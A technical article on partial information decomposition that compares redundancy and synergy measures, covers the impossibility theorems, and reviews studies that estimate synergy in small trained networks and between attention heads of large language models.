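The "or" statement is what both observers know, and Matthias and colleagues show with XOR that it can be misleading. Suppose both inputs are 0, so the output is 0. One observer sees X₁ = 0 and the other sees X₂ = 0, so both know that at least one input is 0. That leaves three equally likely input pairs, only one of which gives the correct output, so the probability of the correct output drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens for every input pair, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) ≈ −0.585 bits. Since each input alone carries zero information about the output, each unique part must be +0.585 bits, and the synergy is 0.415 bits instead of 1.

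### The two-bit copy test

Each cell of the table gives redundancy and then synergy, in bits.

| Case | Minimum specific information | MMI | Bertschinger | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.415 |
| AND | 0.311, 0.5 | 0.311, 0.5 | 0.311, 0.5 | 0.123, 0.311 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.415, 0.415 |
| Two-bit copy | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.415, 0.415 |

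MMI assigns the copy one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although one source reveals only the first bit of the target and the other only the second. Minimum specific information gives the same result because each source provides 1 bit about every value of Y. As Matthias and colleagues recount, Harder and colleagues objected that this treats having the same amount of information as having the same information. They proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy of two sources about their own combination to equal the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent bits.

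The Bertschinger measure is the only one in the table that meets this requirement, and the only one that distinguishes the copy from the cancellation example. The choice of measure also matters for the pairwise system in the previous section, which is the two-bit copy with an irrelevant shared bit added to both sources. PID can distinguish that system from a shared bit plus XOR only with a suitable definition of redundancy.

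The identity property is not obviously correct, however. According to Matthias and colleagues, Bertschinger and others have argued that it need not hold if redundancy means shared knowledge. For example, if both bits in the copy are 0, each observer can rule out the target (1,1), so they share some knowledge. Ruling out one of four equally likely values gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, which is the redundancy that the shared-exclusions measure assigns.

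Under the Bertschinger measure, redundancy about a target can increase when we discard part of the target. Two independent bits X₁ and X₂ have no redundancy about the pair (X₁,X₂), but they have 0.311 bits of redundancy about their AND, even though the AND is a function of the pair.

These differences matter when searching a network for XOR-like structure. MMI assigns one bit of synergy to two neurons that encode different features if the target consists of both features. Shared exclusions assigns 0.415 bits of synergy to both XOR and the copy, so the synergy alone cannot distinguish them, though the sign of the redundancy can.

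### Three or more sources

With three sources, information can be redundant and synergistic at once. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are the inputs to an XOR and source 3 equals their XOR. The XOR is available from source 3 alone, and also from sources 1 and 2 together. Williams and Beer write this part as {3}{12}, where each bracket holds a smallest group of sources that can provide the information. In an example from Griffith and Koch, three sources each hold a different pair of three fair bits, and Y is the parity of all three bits. No single source gives any information about Y, but any two determine it, so the one bit of information about Y belongs to the part {12}{13}{23}.

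A list of groups names a valid part if no group in it contains another. Williams and Beer arrange these lists in a lattice, a diagram that shows which redundancies include which others. One list lies below another if every group in the upper list contains some group in the lower. The bottom list is {1}{2}{3}, the information available from any one of the three sources alone, and the top list is {123}. The redundancy at each point of the lattice is the sum of the part there and all the parts below it, so an analyst can find the parts by working upwards and subtracting. For example, only {1}{2}{3} lies below {1}{2}, so the part shared by sources 1 and 2 but not by source 3 is the redundancy of the first two minus the redundancy of all three.

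*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes that the lattice provides a structure but does not determine the sizes of the parts. For n sources, Matthias and colleagues give the number of equations as 2ⁿ − 1 and the number of parts as two less than the Dedekind number for n.

| Sources | Equations | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
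| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources, and a layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. They list several workarounds. An analyst can calculate just the parts of interest, such as the information that a whole group provides but no member provides alone. Some reduced decompositions merge parts so that the number of parts grows linearly with the number of sources. Summaries such as the O-information give only the net balance of synergy and redundancy.

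Another option is to decompose many small subsets, such as all pairs or all triples, and combine the results. This misses parities over more neurons than each subset contains, and it also merges parts that a larger decomposition would separate. The synergy of sources 1 and 2 in a two-source decomposition covers five of the eighteen parts that exist with three sources, including {12} and {12}{3}, the second of which is also available from source 3 alone. A pairwise analysis will therefore find 1 bit of synergy between two XOR inputs whether or not a third neuron already carries the answer. To find out whether the layer carries the answer only jointly, the analyst has to check the other neurons as well.

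### Properties that cannot all hold

Part of the disagreement over definitions is unavoidable, because some properties that researchers want from PID contradict one another. Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no decomposition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, avoid negative parts and have the identity property. Their counterexample has three sources, which are two independent fair bits a and b and their XOR, and its target is all three values together.

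The target contains only 2 bits of information, because any two of the values determine the third. Each of the three sources carries 1 bit about the target, for a total of 3 bits, so some of that information must be redundant if no part is negative. But each pair of sources is independent, and the target contains the same information as that pair. The identity property therefore implies that no pair has any redundancy, which is a contradiction.

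Matthias and colleagues show that the argument needs the identity property only for independent sources. It also relies on an assumption the original proof left unstated, that relabelling the target's values changes nothing. The contradiction requires at least three sources. With two, the Bertschinger measure has all three properties.

Their own main result applies to two sources already and does not involve the identity property. It concerns three properties that mutual information has:

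- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule: the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other part once the first is known.

The proof again uses independent fair bits a and b as sources, and the target is a together with a XOR b. The chain rule splits the redundancy into redundancy about a, plus redundancy about the XOR given a. The first term is 0 because source b carries no information about a. The second is 0 because source a provides no further information about the XOR once a is known. The total redundancy is therefore 0.

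If we start with the XOR instead, the redundancy is again 0, because neither source alone has any information about it. But once the XOR is known, b determines a just as a itself does, so the sources share 1 bit. The total is now 1 bit, even though we have changed only the order of the target's two parts.

The proof works even if some parts are negative. It is enough that a source with no information about the target shares none with the other source, and that two sources which each determine the target share all the information about it. Both conditions seem close to what "redundant" means. The table shows how the four definitions deal with the conflict. None of the definitions changes when values are relabelled.

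| Definition | No negative parts | Chain rule | Identity property | More than two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum specific information | yes | no | no | yes |
| MMI | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bertschinger | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shared exclusions | no | yes | no | yes |

Kolchinsky instead gives up the equations, so synergy no longer has to follow from redundancy. He defines redundancy as the information in the most informative signal that is still less informative than each source. Finding that signal can be recast as an information bottleneck problem. In Williams and Beer's three-valued example, this redundancy is zero. Gomes and Figueiredo calculate that the equations would then require a synergy of −0.251 bits, because the two unique parts, at 0.918 bits each, add up to more than the total of 1.585 bits. Kolchinsky avoids this by defining synergy separately, as the total minus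 the information that at least one source provides.

Matthias and colleagues object that any information X₁ provides about Y is either also available from X₂ or not, so R and U₁ must add up to I(X₁;Y). If they don't, at least one of them is mislabeled. This objection is strong if we want to decompose mutual information, but it matters less if we only want to know how much information the sources provide together that neither provides alone.

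### No settled foundation, or a choice of tools

Some researchers conclude that PID lacks a sound foundation. Sevostianov and Feinerman (2024), in *Synergy as the failure of distributivity*, write that it cannot extend beyond two sources without contradicting itself. They trace the problem to the analogy between information and overlapping sets. Any part of a set C that overlaps with the union of A and B must overlap with A or with B. In XOR, neither input alone shares information with the output, but the two together determine it. They propose a theory that drops this rule. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) also calls for a new framework, and claims to prove that no decomposition based on the lattice can be consistent for all subsets of more than three sources.

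These conclusions depend on which properties PID must have. Williams and Beer's own measure satisfies all the equations for any number of sources without negative parts, but it gives answers many researchers find wrong, such as the bit of redundancy in the copy. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* offers formulas for two sources that satisfy all the properties it calls desirable. By the theorem of Matthias and colleagues, those properties cannot include all three that mutual information has.

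The other response is to choose the definition that suits the question. Riedl and Rosas take this view and note that many definitions agree in practical cases. Matthias and colleagues also consider it premature to abandon PID, and point to networks whose neurons learn successfully by optimising PID quantities. This shows that the quantities are useful for training but, as Matthias and colleagues acknowledge, not that they measure redundancy or synergy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, describe the range of definitions as a "multiverse" of formalisms and check which of the known properties each measure has.

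Choosing a measure based on the question works well when the question is precise. "How synergistic is this layer?" is too vague to determine which measure to use. The Bertschinger measure is a natural choice for finding out whether someone who sees one neuron could ever make better decisions than someone who sees another, and shared exclusions is a natural choice for finding out what both observers know.

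The type of data also limits the choice of measure. Ehrlich and colleagues note that most measures apply only to discrete variables, whereas activations are continuous. Their continuous version of shared exclusions depends on the relative scale of the sources, because "X₁ is near x₁ or X₂ is near x₂" has no fixed meaning until we define "near" for each source. An analyst comparing two neurons with very different activation ranges would first have to choose how to rescale them, and different choices could give different redundancies.

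An analyst who requires only that the parts be non-negative can report a range for synergy instead of choosing a definition. The synergy of two sources is at least the interaction information, or zero if that is negative, and at most the MMI value. For XOR, both limits are 1 bit. The range is 0.189 to 0.5 bits for AND, and 0 to 1 bit for both the two-bit copy and the cancellation example. An analyst who reports MMI synergy also needs to report the lower limit to show that any of the synergy is certain.

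## Measuring synergy in small trained networks

The examples so far started from known probabilities. For a trained network, an analyst must estimate the probabilities from a sample of recorded activations. The result then depends on how finely the analyst measures the activations, and a limited sample can make unrelated neurons look synergistic.

### From recorded activations to an estimate

A typical analysis has six steps:

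1. Choose the sources, such as the neurons of one layer, and the target, such as the correct label or the state of the next layer.
2. Freeze the network's weights, run a set of inputs through it and record the activations.
3. Sort each activation into one of a few levels, or fit a continuous distribution to the activations.
4. Estimate how much information the relevant groups of sources carry about the target, and calculate the synergy from these amounts.
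5. Estimate how much synergy would appear by chance, usually by shuffling the target values among the inputs and repeating the calculation.
6. Repeat the calculation on an untrained network with the same architecture.

With discrete levels, the simplest way to do step 4 is to count how often each combination of source levels and target value occurs and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate.

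The untrained network matters because random weights can produce synergy too. Suppose two hidden neurons each add the XOR inputs a and b. One switches on when the sum exceeds 0.5, which computes OR, and the other when it exceeds 1.5, which computes AND. Each neuron carries 0.311 bits about the XOR and the two together carry the full 1 bit, so the interaction information is +0.378 bits. A random initialisation can contain such a pair by chance.

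### Infinite or constant information

Step 3 can decide the result. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the inputs are continuous, the mutual information between the input and a layer is therefore infinite, because an activation with unlimited decimal places can specify the input with unlimited precision.

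If the inputs come from a finite set, the information is finite but constant. A network almost always maps different inputs to different activations, so the input can be determined exactly from any layer. For 60,000 different, equally likely images, every layer carries log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits about the input, before and after training. Even in an untrained network, each layer also carries all the information about the label, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes.

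Binning the activations gives results that vary, but these depend on the bins. Suppose two hidden neurons compute

h = 0.9a + 0.7b and g = 0.7a + 0.9b.

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), h takes the values 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6, and g takes the values 0, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.6. The table shows how much information, in bits, the binned neurons carry about the XOR of a and b.

| Bin edges | h alone | g alone | Both |
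|---|---|---|---|
| No binning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 1.67 and 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Binning can only reduce the information that a group of neurons carries about a target, but it can raise or lower the synergy. With a bin edge at 0.8, h shows only a and g shows only b, so the bit is entirely synergistic. With bin edges at 0.5 and 1.2, the bit is entirely redundant.

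The rest of the network doesn't use the binned values either, because the next layer receives the exact activations. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, critics of early binning studies concluded that binned estimates at best measure how the activations cluster. Those studies started a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training, a question related to the information bottleneck.

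Another approach is to add random noise to each activation, which makes nearby activations hard to tell apart and the information finite. The amount of information then depends on the noise level. If two equally likely inputs give activations of 0.7 and 0.9, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 preserves nearly all of the one bit that distinguishes them, while a standard deviation of 1 leaves about 0.007 bits.

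The choice of noise or bins is less arbitrary if the noise or binning is part of the network. Ehrlich and colleagues round the activations to four or eight levels during both training and analysis, so later layers receive only the rounded values. The information in a layer is then well defined, and no layer can have more information about the input than the layer before it.

### Why sampling noise looks like synergy

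Suppose a layer has ten binary neurons that are independent of one another and of a binary target whose two values are equally likely, and the analyst records 10,000 samples. The true information about the target is zero for every group of neurons. But ten binary neurons have 1,024 patterns, so each pattern occurs only about ten times. A pattern that occurs ten times has only about a one in four chance of being split evenly between the two target values. Most patterns will therefore seem to favour one value, and these chance imbalances make the plug-in estimate of the information positive.

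If all patterns occur reasonably often, the average error is approximately

(K_X − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where K_X is the number of source patterns, K_Y the number of target values and N the number of samples. For all ten neurons this is 1,023/13,863, or about 0.07 bits. For a single neuron it is 1/13,863, or 0.00007 bits.

| Binary neurons read together | Patterns | Samples per pattern | Spurious information (bits) |
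|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 256 | 39 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.074 |

The joint estimate is too high while the single-neuron estimates are nearly correct, so the error can be mistaken for synergy. Estimated whole-minus-sum synergy is about 0.07 bits. Subtracting the information in the best nine neurons from the information in all ten still gives about 0.035 bits. With twenty neurons there are over a million possible patterns, so nearly every sample has a unique one, and the joint estimate would exceed 0.99 bits even though the neurons are unrelated to the target.

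Shuffling the target values among the samples shows how large this error is. It removes any real relation between the neurons and the target but keeps the number of samples and the relations among the neurons. In the example, the shuffled data would also give about 0.07 bits, so the original result would not be evidence of a real relation. Riedl and Rosas note that researchers often correct a related emergence score in this way, using a permuted null model.

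However, subtracting the shuffled value can overcorrect. If the target is the XOR of two of the ten neurons, each pattern determines the target. The plug-in estimate is then 1 bit, which is correct, and subtracting 0.07 bits lowers it to 0.93. Shuffling is more reliable for testing whether there is any information than for correcting the estimated amount.

Comparing a layer with shuffled data also doesn't test for synergy specifically, because a layer in which one neuron carries the answer will score higher than the shuffled data too. To test for synergy, an analyst can shuffle each neuron's values separately among the samples that have the same target value. This preserves each neuron's own relation to the target but removes any information carried by particular combinations of neuron values. In XOR, it reduces the joint information from 1 bit to 0.

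### Estimators for continuous activations

Analysts can avoid bins by assuming that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. The mutual information between two Gaussian variables depends only on their correlation ρ:

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

A similar formula covers groups of variables. The Gaussian copula estimator relaxes the assumption slightly. It ranks each variable's values, replaces them with values from a bell curve in the same order, and then applies the Gaussian formula. Stretching or squeezing a single variable therefore doesn't change the estimate.

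This estimator cannot detect a pure XOR. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent Gaussian variables, and Y is a Gaussian variable with random magnitude that is positive when exactly one of them is positive and negative otherwise. X₁ and X₂ together carry 1 bit about Y, which is its sign, but all the correlations are zero, so the estimate is 0 bits.

The synergy that the estimator finds can come from simple addition. If Y is the sum of X₁, X₂ and independent noise, all with the same variance, each source carries 0.29 bits about Y and the two together carry 0.79 bits, so MMI gives 0.5 bits of synergy.

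Nearest-neighbour estimators make weaker assumptions. For each sample, they find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour using all the variables together, then count the samples within that distance on each variable alone. If X and Y are strongly related, samples that are close in X are usually close in Y too, so few samples are close in only one of them. The method can detect XOR but needs many samples when there are many variables.

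The continuous version of shared exclusions that Ehrlich and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses an estimator of this kind. They also list other continuous measures, including a continuous version of the Bertschinger measure by Pakman and colleagues. Their own measure is affected by the scale of the sources. They suggest that sources of the same kind need no rescaling, but that sources measuring the same quantity in different units should be rescaled or standardised. They also suggest using only the ranks of the values, which makes the result independent of each source's scale.

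Ranks don't depend on the scale of a neuron's activation, so they seem a natural choice for neurons with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary because we can double its activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. However, a ReLU neuron is often zero for many inputs, and tied values have no natural ranking. The 2024 paper tested the estimator on a simulated energy management system, not on a neural network.

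### Networks that learn logic gates and several tasks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues investigated when networks come to rely on synergy. Earlier brain research had found more synergy in regions that combine information from several senses. Proca and colleagues trained small networks on tasks that differ in how much they require combining inputs.

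The simplest tasks were two logic gates with two input bits. In COPY, the correct output is the first bit, and the second is irrelevant. In XOR, the correct output is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Proca and colleagues trained ten networks per setting, each with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons and different random starting weights.

The sources were the neurons of one layer (or the inputs), and the target was the joint state of the whole next layer, not the correct answer. The results therefore describe how information passes between layers. Proca and colleagues sorted the activations into three bins between 0 and 5 and used the plug-in estimate. They calculated synergy in two ways:

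- The pairwise measure takes two neurons at a time as the sources and averages the result over all pairs.
- The full-order measure takes the whole layer as the sources and counts the information lost when the least important neuron is missing.

These measures can differ greatly. Suppose a binary target is the XOR of two neurons in a layer of ten, and the other eight are irrelevant. The full-order synergy is zero, because removing an irrelevant neuron loses no information about the target. One of the 45 pairs has 1 bit of synergy, so the pairwise average is about 0.02 bits. If the target is instead the parity of all ten neurons, the full-order synergy is 1 bit and the pairwise average is zero. Proca and colleagues found that, in the trained networks, both measures responded similarly to the task and to changes in training. They mainly report the pairwise measure, as a share of the pair's total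 information.

#### Dropout

Dropout switches off neurons at random during training so that the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. Proca and colleagues tested dropout probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. More dropout led to more redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates. This makes sense because the network can only rely on information that survives when some neurons are missing.

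Dropout also reduced the redundancy and synergy between the inputs and the first hidden layer for COPY, but not for XOR. Proca and colleagues conclude that the COPY networks learned to discard the irrelevant second bit. They are probably right, but the fall in synergy doesn't show that the networks had previously combined the two bits.

The choice of measure explains this. Proca and colleagues used MMI and Williams and Beer's minimum specific information, both of which assign one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy to a two-bit copy. If the target is the layer's whole state, a layer that passes on two independent input bits is such a copy, so half its information counts as synergy. If the layer stops passing on the second bit, redundancy and synergy both fall to zero, leaving one bit of unique information. Agreement between the two measures doesn't rule out this effect, since they share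 this property.

#### Removing neurons

Proca and colleagues also tested whether the networks need their synergistic neurons. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer. They then removed neurons one after another from the trained network by setting their output to zero, starting with either the highest or the lowest scores.

Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, especially in XOR networks, which failed quickly even when trained with dropout. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons had been removed.

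This is the study's most direct evidence that synergy matters for performance, because it comes from changing the network. But a ReLU neuron that is zero for every input carries no information, so its MMI synergy with any other neuron is also zero. These neurons rank last, and removing them does no harm. Inactive neurons could therefore account for part of the difference. Ranking the neurons by the information they carry individually would be a useful control. Proca and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which can all be true at once: synergistic neurons may carry more information in total, the task may require that information, and damage to one neuron may spoil the information it carries jointly with others. They leave separating these to future work.

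#### Adding a third input

The next experiments used the logic gates in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D environment. An agent stands on a platform between two pits, one with a reward of 4 and one with a penalty of −1. Barriers around the agent represent the input bits, with a wall for 0 and a cardboard box for 1. The gate's output determines which pit has the reward. The agent learns by trial and error, and its network again has two hidden layers of ten neurons.

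Some agents learned two-bit XOR and then three-bit XOR, the parity of three barriers. Their synergy increased significantly between the end of the first task and the end of the second. Other agents went from two-bit XOR to versions with longer platforms, which require more steps but no additional inputs. These agents learned all of the tasks, but their synergy did not increase significantly. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy rises when a network has to integrate another source of information, not merely when it learns something new.

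The second comparison is a good control for additional training, but the agents never learned three-bit XOR accurately, so the increase cannot show that they computed it. The increase could partly be another effect of the two-bit copy. Suppose the three barriers are independent fair bits and the first hidden layer passes on two of them unchanged. One of the three pairs of barriers then has a synergy share of one half and the other two have none, so the average is 1/6. If the layer also starts to pass on the third bit, all three pairs have a share of one half, and the average triples to 1/2 without any integration.

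#### Two tasks at once

For the last experiments, Proca and colleagues used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a hidden state, here of ten neurons, between steps. In each task, the network receives two stimuli and must identify which is stronger. The stimuli belong to one of two modalities, which are separate sets of input values. In the "contextual" versions, the network also receives stimuli from the other modality and must ignore them.

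Each network learned two tasks, either one after the other or interleaved. The tasks used the same modality in two of the six possible pairs and different modalities in the other four.

| Pair of tasks | One after the other | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Same modality | similar accuracy and synergy | similar accuracy and synergy |
| Different modalities | lower accuracy, lower synergy | higher accuracy, higher synergy |

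Networks that learned tasks in different modalities one after the other partly forgot the first task. Networks trained on the same tasks interleaved had to handle both, and they had significantly more synergy than networks trained on interleaved tasks in a single modality. Proca and colleagues take this as evidence that synergy supports flexible use of several kinds of information.

The synergy estimates for these networks use the Gaussian copula, which cannot detect pure XOR but counts additive combinations as synergy. The result therefore shows that the hidden state depends jointly on more sources when the network has to use both modalities, but not whether it combines them in an XOR-like way.

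#### How far the estimates can be trusted

Sampling bias is unlikely to matter for the logic gates, because with two input bits a frozen network has only four activation patterns in each layer, and an analyst can easily observe each of them many times. The choice of bins is a greater concern. With three equally wide bins, neurons h and g from the earlier example would always fall in the lowest bin and seem to carry no information. Proca and colleagues therefore repeated the logic-gate and Animal-AI analyses with 3, 4, 5 and 10 bins chosen to hold equal numbers of samples, and found qualitatively similar results. Networks with twenty neurons per layer also behaved similarly on the logic gates.

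Bias is more of a problem in the larger tasks, even for pairs of neurons, because the next layer can be in many states. Suppose it has 100 equally common states in 10,000 samples. Two unrelated neurons with three levels each would show about 0.06 bits of spurious information together and 0.014 bits each, which gives about 0.04 bits of MMI synergy. Proca and colleagues tested each Animal-AI network on all the configurations of its curriculum, so comparisons between stages of training used the same inputs. This removes one source of error, but the bias can still change during training because the number of states a layer takes can change. The paper's main text reports no bias correction and no comparison with shuffled targets or untrained networks.

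Riedl and Rosas (2026) cite the finding that synergy increases with diverse tasks, and research in which reservoir computers (recurrent networks with fixed internal connections) evolved towards synergistic dynamics and benefited from them. They suggest that learning selects for synergy rather than producing it as a by-product. The evidence from Proca and colleagues is consistent with this, but it would be much stronger if the measure didn't count passing on independent inputs as synergy.

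### How many neurons must be read together

Ehrlich and colleagues asked a different question in their 2022 study: how many neurons does an observer need, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct label? Their answer is a number they call representational complexity. It uses the parts of a full partial information decomposition:

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

The sum runs over all parts α, where Π(α) is the size of part α in bits and m(α) is the number of sources in the smallest group that provides it. For example, m is 1 for {3}{12}, because source 3 alone is enough, and 2 for {12}{345}. C is therefore the average of m, weighted by information. With two sources, the formula reduces to C = 1 + S/I, where S is the synergy and I is the pair's total information.

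C is meant to be 1 if all the information is available from single neurons, and n if all of it requires all n neurons. The exact values depend on the redundancy measure, and this study uses shared exclusions.

| Representation | C |
|---|---|
| One neuron per label, active only for that label | 1 |
| Four labels as two binary digits, each held by two neurons | 1.21 |
| XOR of two binary neurons | 1.42 |
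| Sixteen labels as four binary digits | 1.67 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels, each cut into high and low | 1.89 |
| Parity of three such neurons | 2.83 |

The value of C for two binary neurons follows from the 0.415 bits of synergy that shared exclusions assigns to XOR. Intuitively, C should be 2, because neither neuron alone provides any information about the output. The statement "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂" is less misleading when neurons have eight levels. It then covers 15 of the 64 possible pairs of levels, 7 of which have the correct output, so it lowers the probability of the correct output only from 1/2 to 7/15, and C is close to 2. The number of activation levels therefore affects C even if the network's task stays the same.

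C can also be 1 when no neuron chosen in advance reliably identifies the label. With ten equally common labels and one neuron per label, a single neuron carries only 0.47 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the label. C is still 1 because the active neuron always identifies the label, but a neuron chosen in advance is usually inactive.

#### Results across layers and training

Ehrlich and colleagues first trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The networks had seven layers, including three successive hidden layers of only five neurons each, because a full decomposition is not feasible for more than five. Each neuron had eight activation levels. Over 20 training runs, accuracy averaged 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on new ones.

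C decreased during training and was lower in later layers, so information about the digit became available from fewer neurons at a time. In a larger network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, C stayed level until about the tenth pass through the data and then fell almost to 1 in the last two hidden layers. That network reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 68.9% on new ones.

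The output layer may force this simplification, since it has one neuron per label and therefore a C of 1. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained MNIST networks to output the digit in binary, which has a C of 1.46. C rose briefly in the hidden layers and then fell below 1.46, so the output format cannot fully explain the simplification.

These results can be consistent with those of Proca and colleagues, who found more synergy after networks had learned more, because the two studies measure information about different targets. One uses the correct label, and the other uses the whole state of the next layer. A network can make the label easy to read from single neurons while its layers pass on more and more independent facts. Ehrlich and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Tax and colleagues in which pairs of neurons in generative networks moved towards unique information about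 the target late in training.

The decrease from layer to layer depends on the measure. Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with a measure, based on work by Reing and colleagues, of how much uncertainty about the label falls on average when an observer reads k neurons instead of k − 1. This measure decreased only early in training and did not consistently decrease from layer to layer. A geometric measure, the number of dimensions that the activations locally occupy, also fell with training but showed no consistent order among the layers.

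Ehrlich and colleagues prefer C partly because they find its pattern intuitive, which is a weak reason on its own. But Reing's approach does have a clear drawback. Suppose one of five neurons carries the whole answer and the others carry nothing. If an observer reads the neurons in random order, each is equally likely to be the right one, so Reing's approach assigns a fifth of the information to each group size from one to five. The average group size is 3, although one neuron is enough. C would be 1 here with any redundancy measure that rules out negative parts. Ehrlich and colleagues used shared exclusions, which allows negative parts, and their version of C has a similar drawback. For one binary neuron that carries the answer and one that is irrelevant, their C is 1.42, the same as for XOR, and Reing's approach gives 1.5.

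#### Training images and new images

The 60,000 training images can be treated as the complete set of inputs, so C describes, without sampling error, how the network represents them. Ehrlich and colleagues warn of sampling bias for new images, which are only a sample of all possible handwritten digits. They found that, late in training, C was consistently higher for new images than for training images.

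The gap was especially wide when the labels were random. The networks could then succeed only by memorising, and they reached 30% accuracy on the training images and 10.2%, about chance level, on the others. C peaked on both sets after about 200 passes through the data, then fell on the training images but stayed high on the others.

Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that C might help researchers study overfitting. For random labels, sampling bias seems a simpler explanation of a high C. The neurons carry no true information about the labels of new images, so any estimated information comes from coincidences, which mostly involve several neurons at once. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible patterns. If 1,000 of them occurred among 60,000 test images, the expected spurious information would be about 0.11 bits for the five neurons together and less than 0.001 bits for each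 alone. Most of this information would be counted as synergy, so C would be high.

Similar coincidences exist among the training images, where they count as real information because the images are treated as the complete set. They may make up a larger share of the total early in training, when the layers separate the digits poorly, and so contribute to the high initial values of C. Shuffling the labels after each stage of training, rather than training a network on random labels, would measure this contribution.

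#### Larger layers

Ehrlich and colleagues tried two ways of analysing a layer of ten neurons. In the first, they repeatedly calculated C for five neurons chosen at random. C again fell during training but varied widely between subsets. They rejected this approach because leaving neurons out can make C too low or too high. The pairwise averages that Proca and colleagues used have the same weakness, which Ehrlich and colleagues warn is worst early in training, when C is high.

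The second way is to combine neurons into groups and treat each group as a single source. For groups of d neurons, they prove that

C_groups ≤ C ≤ d × C_groups.

In the ten-neuron layer, the value for pairs of neurons also fell during training. A value of 1.2 for pairs means that the true C is between 1.2 and 2.4. But a layer of 1,000 neurons would require five groups of 200, and the same value would then mean only that the true C is between 1.2 and 240.

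## Synergy between components of large language models

A full decomposition is not feasible for layers with thousands of neurons, so researchers have measured larger components of language models, mainly attention heads. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every attention head gathers information from the tokens so far, weighting some more than others, and outputs a vector that the model adds to its running state. Even a small model has hundreds of heads, so researchers measure them in pairs.

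### A time series for every head

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, borrowed their method from brain research, which had found more redundancy in regions that handle sensation and movement as well as more synergy in regions that combine information. To look for a similar division in language models, they took these steps:

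1. They gave each model 60 prompts, ten from each of six categories: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding.
2. The model wrote a 100-token response to each prompt. At every token they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. For each pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the two current values carry about the two next values.
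4. They averaged each head's synergy over all its partners, and did the same for its redundancy.
5. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

Step 3 uses integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to systems that change over time. If X₁ and X₂ are the current values and X₁′ and X₂′ the next ones, the quantity it splits is

I(X₁,X₂; X₁′,X₂′).

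At any token, the information in a pair of heads can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic. Combining these four types at one token with the same four at the next gives 16 parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these parts, persistent synergy, which is information that only the two heads together hold at both tokens, and persistent redundancy, which is information that each head holds at both tokens.

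Suppose each head's value is a fair bit. If the bits change at random but their XOR stays the same, the pair has 1 bit of persistent synergy. If the two heads always match and the current bit determines the next, the pair has 1 bit of persistent redundancy.

### Synergy in the middle layers

In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, attention heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as the most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they used its experts as the components instead of its heads.

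To check whether the pattern was a by-product of the architecture, they analysed snapshots of Pythia-1B, a model whose developers published its weights at many stages of training. At the earliest stages the ranks showed no pattern across layers, and the peak in the middle developed gradually. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern, at least in that model. It doesn't show that total synergy increased, because a head's rank is only relative to the other heads in the same network.

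Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same measure to Qwen3-8B-Base while the model solved school-level maths problems. They also found the synergistic heads mainly in the middle layers. Synergy rose more gradually with depth when they analysed only the MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow attention in each layer), and peaked more sharply when they included attention as well.

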